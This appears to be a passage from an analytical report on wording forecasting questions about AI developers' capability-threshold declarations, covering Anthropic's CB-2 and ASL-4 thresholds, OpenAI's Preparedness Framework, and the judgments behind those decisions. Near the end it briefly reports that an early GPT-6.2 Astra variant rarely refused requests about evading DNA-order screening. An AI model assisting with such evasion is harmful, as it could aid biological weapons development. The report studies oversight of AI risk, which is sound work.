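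A trial on catastrophic biological scenarios had similar results. Five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps. In chemistry, people with the model did significantly better than a small group with only the internet, but the model had difficulty going beyond the published literature without specialised prompting.

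Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. It also gave the good scores somewhat less weight because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and because getting the best science out of a model still takes a lot of expertise.

No score was decisive, and much depended on how people interpreted the model's mistakes. The outside reviewers at MCNAIR found that Anthropic's later case for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 as well rested mostly on weaknesses in judgment, ideas and technical guidance that appeared when people worked with the model. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, also stayed below CB-2, which FutureSearch attributed to persistent errors of scientific judgment.

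Anthropic's conclusion on Mythos 5 seems defensible. CB-2 requires that a model be able to substitute for a world-class specialist across a whole weapons project, and the evidence of substitution covered only parts of one. But that conclusion can still hold if the model increases risk. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. The answer to a forecasting question about a CB-2 determination would not have reflected either judgment.

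Anthropic did change its safeguards. Its classifiers had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and models had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore introduced new classifiers that redirected most biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

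Anthropic soon loosened these restrictions. On 7 August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced narrower classifiers that had cut transfers of biology-related requests to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still transferred. Anthropic did not announce a new judgment on CB-2 with this change, but the same post said that Fable 5 could provide "significant uplift" to a malicious actor, for example in developing a biological weapon. A question that asked only whether Anthropic would report significant uplift could have resolved Yes on that sentence, while a question about CB-2 would have stayed at No.

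### Whether the June 2026 restrictions were "ASL-4-equivalent"

FutureSearch's question about an "ASL-4-equivalent" determination by 21 May 2027 resolves Yes on either a formal statement that a model crosses a next-tier threshold (CB-2, the next cybersecurity threshold or the threshold for automated AI research) or "activation of equivalent next-tier safeguards". The second condition can be met even if Anthropic has determined that all its models are below the thresholds, and the restrictions on Fable 5 are the obvious candidate for meeting it.

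The argument for Yes begins with Anthropic's plan for CB-2. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, covering the most likely routes to a novel weapon. That fairly describes what it did in June, when it extended its classifiers to much more of biology because of concern about novel weapons. Version 3.4 took effect a month after the launch, but its list of changes does not mention this part of the plan.

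Anthropic also has no higher tier of biological safeguards to activate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes a commitment to maintain at least ASL-3 protections when models reach the chemical and biological thresholds. If the June restrictions don't count, it is hard to say which biological safeguards would.

The argument for No is that Anthropic did not present the restrictions as safeguards for the next tier. It had just concluded that the model was below that tier, and it kept its existing ASL-3 security controls. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model without its biological safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

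That admission matters because Anthropic's policy contains two standards for CB-2. One is the company's own plan, and the other is its recommendation for the whole industry, which calls for security that would probably defeat even well-resourced attackers. "ASL-4-equivalent" could easily mean this higher standard, which the June restrictions did not meet. Even Anthropic's own plan includes identifying the most worrying threats and sharing recommendations with policymakers, which classifiers can't do.

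In November 2026, FutureSearch still treated the question as open, giving a 78% chance of a qualifying event by the deadline. Counting the June restrictions would already have resolved it. FutureSearch thought the most likely qualifying event was activation of the safeguards for automated AI research. It also recognised that Anthropic might describe new security measures as policy updates without announcing an "activation", which would leave forecasters arguing about the wording.

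No is the better answer, because Anthropic named the standard when it activated ASL-3, and forecasters can reasonably expect it to do the same for the next tier. But someone who compared the Fable 5 restrictions with Anthropic's published plan would have good grounds for answering Yes. The question also has a deadline but no start date, so it is unclear whether an activation in June 2026 could be too early to count. Most of this dispute would have been avoided if the question had included a start date and required Anthropic to identify the safeguards as the ones linked to a named threshold.

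### Questions that rule out hedging

Another approach is to make the developer's certainty part of the resolution criteria. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required Anthropic to assert this "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". After the Claude Opus 4 announcement, its creator planned to resolve the question Yes the next morning unless anyone objected. Someone then quoted Anthropic's "not yet determined" wording, which the creator thought seemed like significant hedging, and the creator decided to wait for a final determination. Many bettors apparently expected a Yes anyway, since Manifold showed a probability of 89% at one point after the announcement.

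Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* counted Anthropic's announcement provisionally. The rules already included a six-month wait after the first qualifying disclosure, in case an older model turned out to have qualified earlier. The announcement would stop counting if Anthropic decided during that wait that the model was only ASL-2. The question resolved on 24 November 2025. This is a practical way to deal with a developer that may never return to the subject, but it treats silence as confirmation. Forecasters learned that Anthropic had not withdrawn the precaution, but not whether it had found the precaution necessary.

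Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* required a clear disclosure that Anthropic had trained a model and "found it to qualify". It included a clause annulling the question if Anthropic adopted a policy against disclosure, permanently stopped developing AI or closed down. Anthropic instead published a long report without making a finding, an outcome the clause did not cover.

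It is safer for a question to list the phrases that do not count toward a Yes, such as "treating as", "cannot rule out" and "as a precaution", than to ban hedging in general. A general ban protects against a hasty Yes, but developers nearly always include some caution when they write about biological weapons, so a strict resolver could answer No to almost anything. Resolvers can also disagree about what counts as a hedge, as they might over OpenAI's mixed wording on GPT-6 Astra.

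The ban doesn't help if the threshold itself is undefined. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* used the same condition, but it quoted Anthropic's early description of ASL-4 as "not yet defined". Forecasters therefore knew how definite Anthropic's statement had to be, but not what reaching ASL-4 would mean.

### Four wordings applied to three models

The table applies four sample wordings to the statements on Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 appears twice because Anthropic judged it against two thresholds.

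| Sample wording | Claude Opus 4 (CBRN-3) | ChatGPT agent (High) | Claude Mythos 5 (CB-1) | Claude Mythos 5 (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The developer states that it has determined that a named model has crossed the threshold." | No | No | No | No |
| "The developer states that a named model has crossed the threshold, that it is treating the model as if it had, or that it cannot rule this out." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
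| "The developer puts into force the safeguards that its framework links to the threshold." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| "According to the developer, a model has reached the threshold." | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |

The question includes the phrase "cannot rule this out" because of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to that model without stating that it was treating the model as over the threshold, so the resolution of a question that mentioned only "treating" would have been open to dispute.

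Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so the answers for Mythos 5 in the safeguards row count them as one model. A question writer should state this in the question, because Anthropic made its CB-2 judgment about Mythos 5 but put the new restrictions on Fable 5. A resolver who treated them as separate models could answer No.

The last wording sounds the most natural but causes the most trouble, because "reached" could refer to any of the three events. Resolvers may be lenient. Metaculus, for example, accepted OpenAI's precautionary treatment of ChatGPT agent as a High score.

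### Wording for each purpose

A question about whether a developer will commit itself to a finding should ask for a determination and exclude anything weaker. An example is "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will Anthropic publish a statement that it has determined that a named model crosses CB-2? Statements that it is treating a model as crossing CB-2, or cannot rule this out, do not count." This question will probably resolve No, but that would not be evidence that the model is safe.

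Precautionary treatment is the better event for an early warning, provided that the question asks about the first time it happens. The question would accept a determination that a model crosses CB-2, a statement that Anthropic is treating a model as crossing it, or a statement that Anthropic cannot rule this out. It should state that new safeguards alone do not count. The question would have resolved No for Mythos 5, and a Yes for a later model would mark a change in Anthropic's position. Asking the same question about CB-1 would be almost pointless because Anthropic now places new frontier models there by default.

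If a policymaker cares more about protections than thresholds, the question should describe the protection and omit the threshold: "On 31 December 2027, according to Anthropic's published documentation, will its most capable generally available model block virology research requests from users without special access, or send them to a weaker model?" Fable 5 would have met this condition both before and after the August 2026 changes. A writer who cares about gaps like the one in the contractors' chats should also list which users and products the protection must cover. A fixed date works better here than "activates by" because a developer can switch on a safeguard and later weaken it.

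Researchers who want to follow a developer's position over time can use one question with several answers. It might ask what Anthropic will conclude about CB-2 in the system card for its next model that advances its capability frontier: crossed, treated as crossed or not ruled out, not crossed, or no conclusion. Mythos 5 would go under "not crossed", along with models for which the judgment was easy. Splitting that category into confident and uncertain judgments would bring back the argument about hedging. It would be better to add a second question about a published result, such as whether generalist teams again match or beat specialist teams if Anthropic repeats the tabletop exercise. That question would be annulled if Anthropic does not repeat it.

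## Wording a question so that it survives changes to the framework

Metaculus opened its question on CBRN level 4 on 25 June 2025 and plans to resolve it in 2036. Anthropic abolished that level eight months after the question opened, but the estimate from the question's three forecasters, 16 October 2027, is still on record.

Question writers can't stop a developer from changing its framework, but they can decide beforehand what happens to the question if it does. Changes are common. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them in 2026, and OpenAI replaced much of its scale in a single revision. These are the changes that mattered most to question writers:

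| Date | Framework | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Used safety levels to describe models; promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Set up four risk categories and four levels |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Made the levels sets of safeguards; added separate capability thresholds |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added CBRN-4; dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
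| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Cut the levels to High and Critical; dropped persuasion |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Narrowed the ASL-3 security standard |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Stopped defining future levels; replaced CBRN-4 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Rewrote the threshold for novel weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research |

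### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic redefined the levels in October 2024 to match safeguards to particular capabilities instead of broad categories of model, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each change. This made the policy easier to run but harder to forecast, because Anthropic no longer had an official reason to call a model "ASL-3" and no score fixed in advance would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

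In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) before reaching the level below it. It argued that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, and committed to reconsidering all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, objected that the company had released the model without keeping its 2023 promise.

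Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that Anthropic had originally promised "warning sign evaluations" too, which are tests that would show a model was getting close to a threshold. Lovely seems right, since a one-sentence threshold is not a test. The article also reported that Anthropic's main version history did not mention the change, which appeared only in a linked document comparing the two texts, so a forecaster who read only the version history would have missed it.

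The security standard changed on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people ASL-3 had to stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excludes all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Lovely considered this change a more significant retreat than the broken promise. Anthropic reasoned that CBRN-3 was about many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. That is plausible, but a question about ASL-3 security that opened in April would have resolved in May under an easier standard with the same name.

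Version 3.0 went further and removed ASL-4 from the policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more. It had since found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and thought one company might be unable to provide some of the higher protections alone. It could have made ASL-4 easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Anthropic now uses ASL labels only for protections it already has. For future capabilities, it describes the kind of safety argument a developer should make rather than listing controls, an approach it considers "overly rigid".

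GovAI reported that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after this rewrite, which also removed an implied promise to pause development if the company could not keep risks acceptable. GovAI's researchers were negative at first, but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments Anthropic would not follow. That is a good defence of the policy, but it doesn't help anyone resolve a question. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and resolution criteria are supposed to prevent that kind of disagreement.

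The thresholds for automated AI research changed too. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher, but that crossing it was becoming difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, it replaced AI R&D-4 and the more demanding AI R&D-5 with a single threshold close to the latter. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) covers both old thresholds and stays open until 2041, but only AI R&D-5 has an obvious successor.

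### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework covered cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and scored models before and after adding protections. In April 2025, it dropped the Low and Medium levels and the two sets of scores. High now required safeguards before release, and Critical required them during development as well. OpenAI also narrowed CBRN to biology and chemistry, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of areas for further research. It replaced model autonomy with AI self-improvement and decided to handle persuasion through other policies.

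The revised framework kept the label "High" but changed its definition. Previously, a model could reach High on CBRN by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat, or by enabling someone with basic training to create a CBRN threat. Now only the second qualifies as High, and only for known biological and chemical threats. Enabling an expert to develop a novel threat now falls under Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous.

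The Metaculus question on OpenAI's CBRN risk required a High score before protections, a score OpenAI had stopped issuing by the time it classified ChatGPT agent. Metaculus still resolved the question Yes. This was reasonable because the new definition of High is narrower than the old one, so a model that meets it would nearly always have met the old one. A No would have been less reliable, because a model that helped novices with radiological weapons, for example, could have been High in 2024 and received no rating in 2025.

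### A model that meets CBRN-4 but not CB-2

Anthropic has had three definitions of its upper biological threshold. The second, from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lasted three months.

| | CBRN-4 (March 2025) | Novel weapons (February 2026) | CB-2 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |
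| Who receives the help | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team |
| Amount of help | Substantial uplift | Significant help | Enough to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist |
| Minimum potential harm | Not stated | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The May rewrite therefore required more help from the model to reach the threshold, but less harm from the weapon. Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern".

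Suppose a model allows a state laboratory to produce a known biological agent in half the usual time. The model could meet the old threshold, CBRN-4, because Anthropic listed "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one form of uplift. It could not meet the new threshold, CB-2, on that basis because the weapon isn't novel. CBRN-4 would also cover a model that helped only with nuclear weapons, but CB-2 would not.

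The opposite case, a model that meets CB-2 but not CBRN-4, is harder to construct. A model might replace the one specialist a well-funded private team lacks, but add little to a state programme that already employs such people. It would meet CB-2, but probably not CBRN-4 if a resolver used the summary definition, which is about state programmes. But in an appendix to version 2.2, Anthropic also defined CBRN-4 as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state team. Under that definition, a resolver might decide that the model met both.

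Two weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but also thought it could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons, which is close to the wording of CBRN-4. A question that used the 2025 definition could therefore have led to a serious dispute in June 2026, while a question about CB-2 had a clear answer.

### What could now resolve the ASL-4 question

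Metaculus has a question on when Anthropic will reach ASL-4. Manifold has a copy, *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, which requires a report from Anthropic and refers readers to Metaculus for the detailed criteria. At one point, bettors on Manifold gave a 35% chance of this happening before the second half of 2027 and 63% before the second half of 2030.

The question's background section lists CBRN-4, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 as thresholds that might lead Anthropic to classify a model as ASL-4. Anthropic has since replaced all three. The section also attributes them to the October 2024 policy, but according to the changelog, Anthropic added CBRN-4 and split the AI research threshold in March 2025. A resolver who looked up the October 2024 version would therefore be reading the wrong document.

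The question would most simply resolve Yes if Anthropic introduced new protections and called them ASL-4. This is still possible because Anthropic uses ASL labels for protections already in place. But forecasters would then be predicting what Anthropic will name its safeguards, and Anthropic could cross all its current thresholds without using the name.

A question could also resolve on a determination that a model crosses CB-2. Forecasting AI Futures treated CBRN-4 and ASL-4 as equivalent, and in 2025 Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require the ASL-4 standards. But under Anthropic's current plan, a model could cross CB-2 and remain subject to the ASL-3 standards.

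The strongest case for a Yes so far concerns AI R&D rather than biology. The AI R&D-5 threshold required at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic declared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, that it had met the successor threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, Anthropic states that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain.

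A finding that relies on expected progress can still resolve the question Yes, because the 2025 definition also allowed projections. The larger problem is that Anthropic now measures something different. AI R&D-5 meant that the world's most capable model advanced by two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic estimated average progress at 35-fold a year in effective training compute, which combines computing power with better methods. The threshold was therefore about 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. The current definition also involves a doubling of the rate of progress, but it no longer sets a fixed number. It compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Anthropic also moved security on the scale once planned for ASL-4 into its recommendations for the whole industry, which it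 does not promise to follow alone.

None of these events is a good reason to resolve the question Yes. Metaculus should annul it unless the detailed criteria provide for a successor. The probability now depends heavily on whether Anthropic will reuse an old label, but most readers would take it as a forecast of dangerous capabilities.

### Clauses that deal with changed definitions

The most obvious protection is to fix a version of the framework:

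> "CB-2" means the threshold headed "Novel chemical/biological weapons production" in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 8 July 2026. Later versions do not change its meaning here.

Tying a question to one version of a framework keeps its meaning stable, but the developer may stop making judgments under that version. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* specified version 1.0 of the ASL scale. Under that version, a model could reach ASL-3 through low-level autonomy. Anthropic's warning sign, as quoted in a discussion on Manifold, was a model that could pass at least half of a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this level of autonomy did not require ASL-3. A later model could therefore have met the original standard without Anthropic ever announcing it.

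A question with a fixed version should also link to an archived copy:

> The text that applies is the copy saved at [archive link] on [date]. If the developer's website differs, use the archived copy.

Archiving a copy of the framework takes little effort and would have revealed the wrong date in the ASL-4 question. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic kept older versions on its website, with documents comparing many of them, but a question that runs for ten years shouldn't rely on that. Even an archived public copy may lack part of the definition. In version 2.2, Anthropic mentioned a list of specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections, but it treated the list as sensitive.

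A successor clause allows the question to follow the developer to a new threshold:

> If Anthropic renames or replaces this threshold, the question applies to the replacement that Anthropic identifies. If Anthropic identifies none, the question applies to the threshold that covers the most similar capability.

If a question switches to the "most similar" threshold when a framework changes, the developer's later judgments can still settle it, but forecasters may be predicting something different from what they agreed to forecast. A CBRN-4 question worded this way would have moved to the February 2026 definition and then to CB-2 within 14 months of Anthropic introducing CBRN-4. The question writer can limit this by stating which features any replacement must keep. People may also disagree about which threshold is "most similar" when a developer merges thresholds or drops one without a replacement.

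Another option is to leave out the developer's labels and describe the capability:

> Anthropic states that one of its models could enable a team without a world-leading specialist to develop a new biological weapon capable of killing at least a million people.

This definition would still apply if the labels changed. But a developer has no reason to write a sentence that matches it, so whoever resolves the question has to decide whether the developer's actual wording is close enough. The million-death figure is precise, but Anthropic has never used it. If the question writer loosens the definition to avoid this problem, a passing remark could satisfy it, as Anthropic's August 2026 comment about "significant uplift" from Fable 5 might have done.

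The writer also needs to decide when to give up on a question:

> This question is annulled if Anthropic has had no published threshold for help with novel biological weapons for 12 months in a row, unless an earlier statement has already resolved it.

A waiting period gives the developer time to publish a replacement. The main drawback of annulment is that it may not happen at random. If developers are more likely to rewrite a threshold when their models are close to it, annulment will remove many of the cases that would have resolved Yes.

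For example, suppose that a model has a 30% chance of crossing a threshold. Annulment removes half of the cases in which it would cross and a tenth of those in which it would not. That leaves 15% of all cases as Yes and 63% as No:

Chance of Yes if the question resolves = 15 ÷ (15 + 63) ≈ 19%

Annulled questions receive no score, so a forecaster who believes the chance of crossing is 30% should answer 19%. Someone who reads that forecast as the chance of a dangerous model will underestimate the risk. Adding a successor clause, so that fewer questions are annulled, reduces this problem.

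Finally, the question can name a person to settle disputes:

> If it is unclear whether these criteria apply, [name] will decide within 30 days, using only documents published before the deadline, and will publish the reasons. If [name] is unavailable, [second name] will decide.

A judge can deal with changes that nobody foresaw, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's opinion as well as the developer's. This is a bigger problem when the question relies on a functional definition, because the judge may have to assess the model's capability, than when the only dispute is which threshold replaced another. A panel would depend less on one person's views but would take more work to organise.

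If one clause in a question fixes the definition permanently and another tells the resolver to follow a replacement, the question must specify which takes priority.

### One question rewritten

The Metaculus question on CBRN level 4 is a single sentence, which asks for the date of Anthropic's first report that a model has got that far. A version written in December 2026 as an early warning might read:

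> **When will Anthropic first state that a model crosses its threshold for novel biological weapons, that it is treating a model as crossing it, or that it cannot rule this out?** The statement must name the model and appear between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029. If there is none, the answer is "after 2029". New safeguards alone do not count, nor do statements about chemical weapons only. The threshold is "Novel chemical/biological weapons production" in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy [archived copy]. If Anthropic replaces it, the replacement applies from its effective date, provided that it still covers help with new biological weapons and requires potential harm at least as great as that of COVID-19. If Anthropic goes 12 months in a row without a threshold that meets these conditions, the question is void unless an earlier statement has already resolved it.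 [Name], or [second name] if the first is unavailable, will settle any dispute within 30 days, using Anthropic's published documents.

The new question runs for three years instead of ten and a half, which gives Anthropic fewer chances to change the threshold. The conditions for a replacement are loose enough to allow changes like those of 2026. If the question had started with the February definition, it would have switched to CB-2 when Anthropic did in May, and the judgment on Mythos 5 would not have resolved it.

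The rewritten question would still become harder to satisfy if Anthropic again increased the amount of help a model must provide to meet the threshold. Requiring any replacement threshold to be equally demanding would prevent this, but the judge would then have to compare phrases such as "significantly help" and "functionally substitute". It would be simpler to run a second question that always uses version 3.4, with the same judge deciding whether Anthropic's published findings meet that version's threshold. If Anthropic raised the threshold, the two forecasts would probably differ, and readers could see from the difference how much the change mattered.

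## How the developer's judgment and incentives affect the result

A carefully worded question can define what counts as a declaration, but people at the company still choose the tests, interpret the results and write the statement that a resolver later looks up. They also have reasons, some of them commercial, to prefer one statement to another.

### From test results to a sentence at Anthropic

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, in which it wrote, "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." Anthropic made several judgments to reach that conclusion.

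The finished model refuses many questions about weapons, so Anthropic had experts work mostly with an earlier version that lacked those safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version had more pronounced weaknesses than the final one, which modestly lowered its confidence in the result. Anthropic kept the model below CB-2 because of those weaknesses, so an error of this kind would favor the lower classification.

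The model did well on the automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, where the bar was 0.80, and 0.58 on the virology questions with images, far above the expert average. It also beat the 75th percentile of skilled human participants at designing RNA sequences. But, as with Mythos 5, high scores on such tests were not enough on their own to put the model over the threshold, so the outcome depended heavily on what people saw when they worked with it.

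Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the choice of raters can affect the result as much as the model does.

Anthropic also repeated the tabletop exercise on rice blast, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, Anthropic's partner in the exercise, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise and that the specialists kept a modest edge. Either side of a dispute over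 whether the model crosses CB-2 could quote part of that conclusion.

Anthropic then named four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found, and gave technical estimates with too much confidence. Anthropic had relied on the first two in its decision on Mythos 5, and red-teaming of the new model revealed the other two. Better prompting and software partly correct all four, so Anthropic had to judge, with no published rule to settle the question, how much they would still hinder a determined attacker.

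Under Anthropic's current policy, in-house experts draft periodic risk reports covering all its models, and colleagues criticise the drafts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. The RSO also approves decisions to release models, interprets the policy where it is unclear and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The RSO can therefore help to write a threshold, decide what it means and approve the release of a model that came close to it.

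Anthropic has some checks on this. It shares the unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The board of directors must approve any change to the policy, but it normally learns of a risk report only after the two executives have approved the report. The board must also approve the report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already create.

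Even the published wording can be read in more than one way. In one part of the system card, Anthropic writes that it "determined" the answer, but in the opening summary it holds the same judgment "with some uncertainty". OpenAI's wording on GPT-6 Astra was similarly mixed.

### The same path at OpenAI

At OpenAI, a committee assesses whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but one person makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand to suggest that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for slower work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

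The group does not have to follow the scores. OpenAI calls the determination a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decisions, without the group if necessary. The board can reverse those decisions.

Setting a threshold in advance should limit OpenAI's discretion, but OpenAI also decides which tests have one. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes new biology tests in the GPT-6.2 Astra system card that OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Without a threshold, OpenAI could give a good score on such a test a lot of weight or very little.

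| Stage | Judgment at Anthropic | Judgment at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Which tests and experts to use, and which version of the model to give them | Which tests to use, and which scores to set as indicative thresholds |
| Interpretation | Which weaknesses disqualify a model | How much weight to give each score, and whether to ask for slower studies |
| Decision | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or a designated person, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
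| Reversal or oversight | Board informed of risk reports; its approval needed in some cases | Board can reverse the decision |
| Publication | How certain the wording should be, and what to redact | How certain the wording should be, and what to summarise or redact |

A developer's staff can change as well as its rules. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Predicting OpenAI's next declaration from its earlier ones assumes that similar people will apply a similar standard.

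### An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1. They agreed with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but criticized how the company had reached that answer.

The reviewers thought the decision depended too heavily on slow, subjective work by a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Such work becomes harder to do well as models improve and companies have less time to test them. Automated tests would be faster, but the newest one for CB-2 that the reviewers could find dated from 28 May.

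They also suspected that Anthropic had not got the best out of the model on the RNA design task. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of one million tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The reviewers priced those tokens at $50 and the humans' time at $150 to $250 an hour:

Human time = 2 to 3 hours × $150 to $250 = $300 to $750

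They estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources overall. This imbalance is a fair criticism of the test, but it probably made little difference to the decision, because Mythos 5.1 had already passed Anthropic's main bar for the task and a higher score would not have removed the weaknesses that the company called disqualifying.

The lack of an outside check is more serious. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, including its ability to act autonomously, but it disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological conclusions. Outsiders did grade some of the tests, with Dyno Therapeutics grading the RNA task and independent experts grading the tabletop exercise, but that is a much narrower job than judging whether the model crosses a threshold.

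OpenAI disclosed more outside work on GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. After OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers, SecureBio found that an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them.

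The reviewers' agreement gives Anthropic's conclusion only a little support, because they worked from the evidence Anthropic chose to publish and could not have known about any result it left out.

### Which way the burden of proof pushes

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay about the Mythos 5 decision, argues that thresholds such as CB-2 may tilt the result toward "not crossed" even when everyone involved is honest. A company cannot ethically test whether its model can take someone all the way to a working weapon, so each test covers only part of the process. A developer needs evidence about the whole process to declare that a model crosses CB-2, but one missing or uncertain part is enough to declare that it does not.

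A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that making a weapon has five stages, that a model really can help enough with all of them, and that the developer has a 90% chance of recognising this at each stage. If the stages are independent:

Chance of declaring that the model crosses = 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The developer would miss a dangerous model about four times in ten, although it was right 90% of the time at each stage.

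The tilt is not always a mistake, since a model that truly fails at one essential stage is below the threshold. The argument is strong when the weakness is doubtful or easy to work around. Some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses may be of this kind, since Anthropic says that better prompting partly corrects them.

The essay proposes adding warning levels between the existing thresholds. A developer would commit in advance to act on results it can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often they have to correct it. The developer would then have to justify not strengthening its protections. These levels would also make good resolution criteria because they would depend less on an overall judgment.

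Precautionary treatment creates the opposite bias. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". Some of OpenAI's tests, like many of Anthropic's, can only rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. If such tests clear a harmless model only 70% of the time, the developer will treat 30% of harmless models as dangerous. Later models may then inherit the label, as they did with CB-1.

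OpenAI has classified uncertain cases both below High and as High. In September 2024 it put o1-preview below High, arguing that making a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that models cannot replace. The model scored 81% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, slightly above the 79% scored by experts with internet access. On a harder test about planning DNA cloning, a near-final version scored 39%, well below the experts' 60%. OpenAI was developing a laboratory study to measure practical help directly, but released the model before finishing it. Ten months later, it treated ChatGPT agent as High, although the evidence again fell short of proof. The models had improved in the meantime, but OpenAI had also changed how it handled uncertainty.

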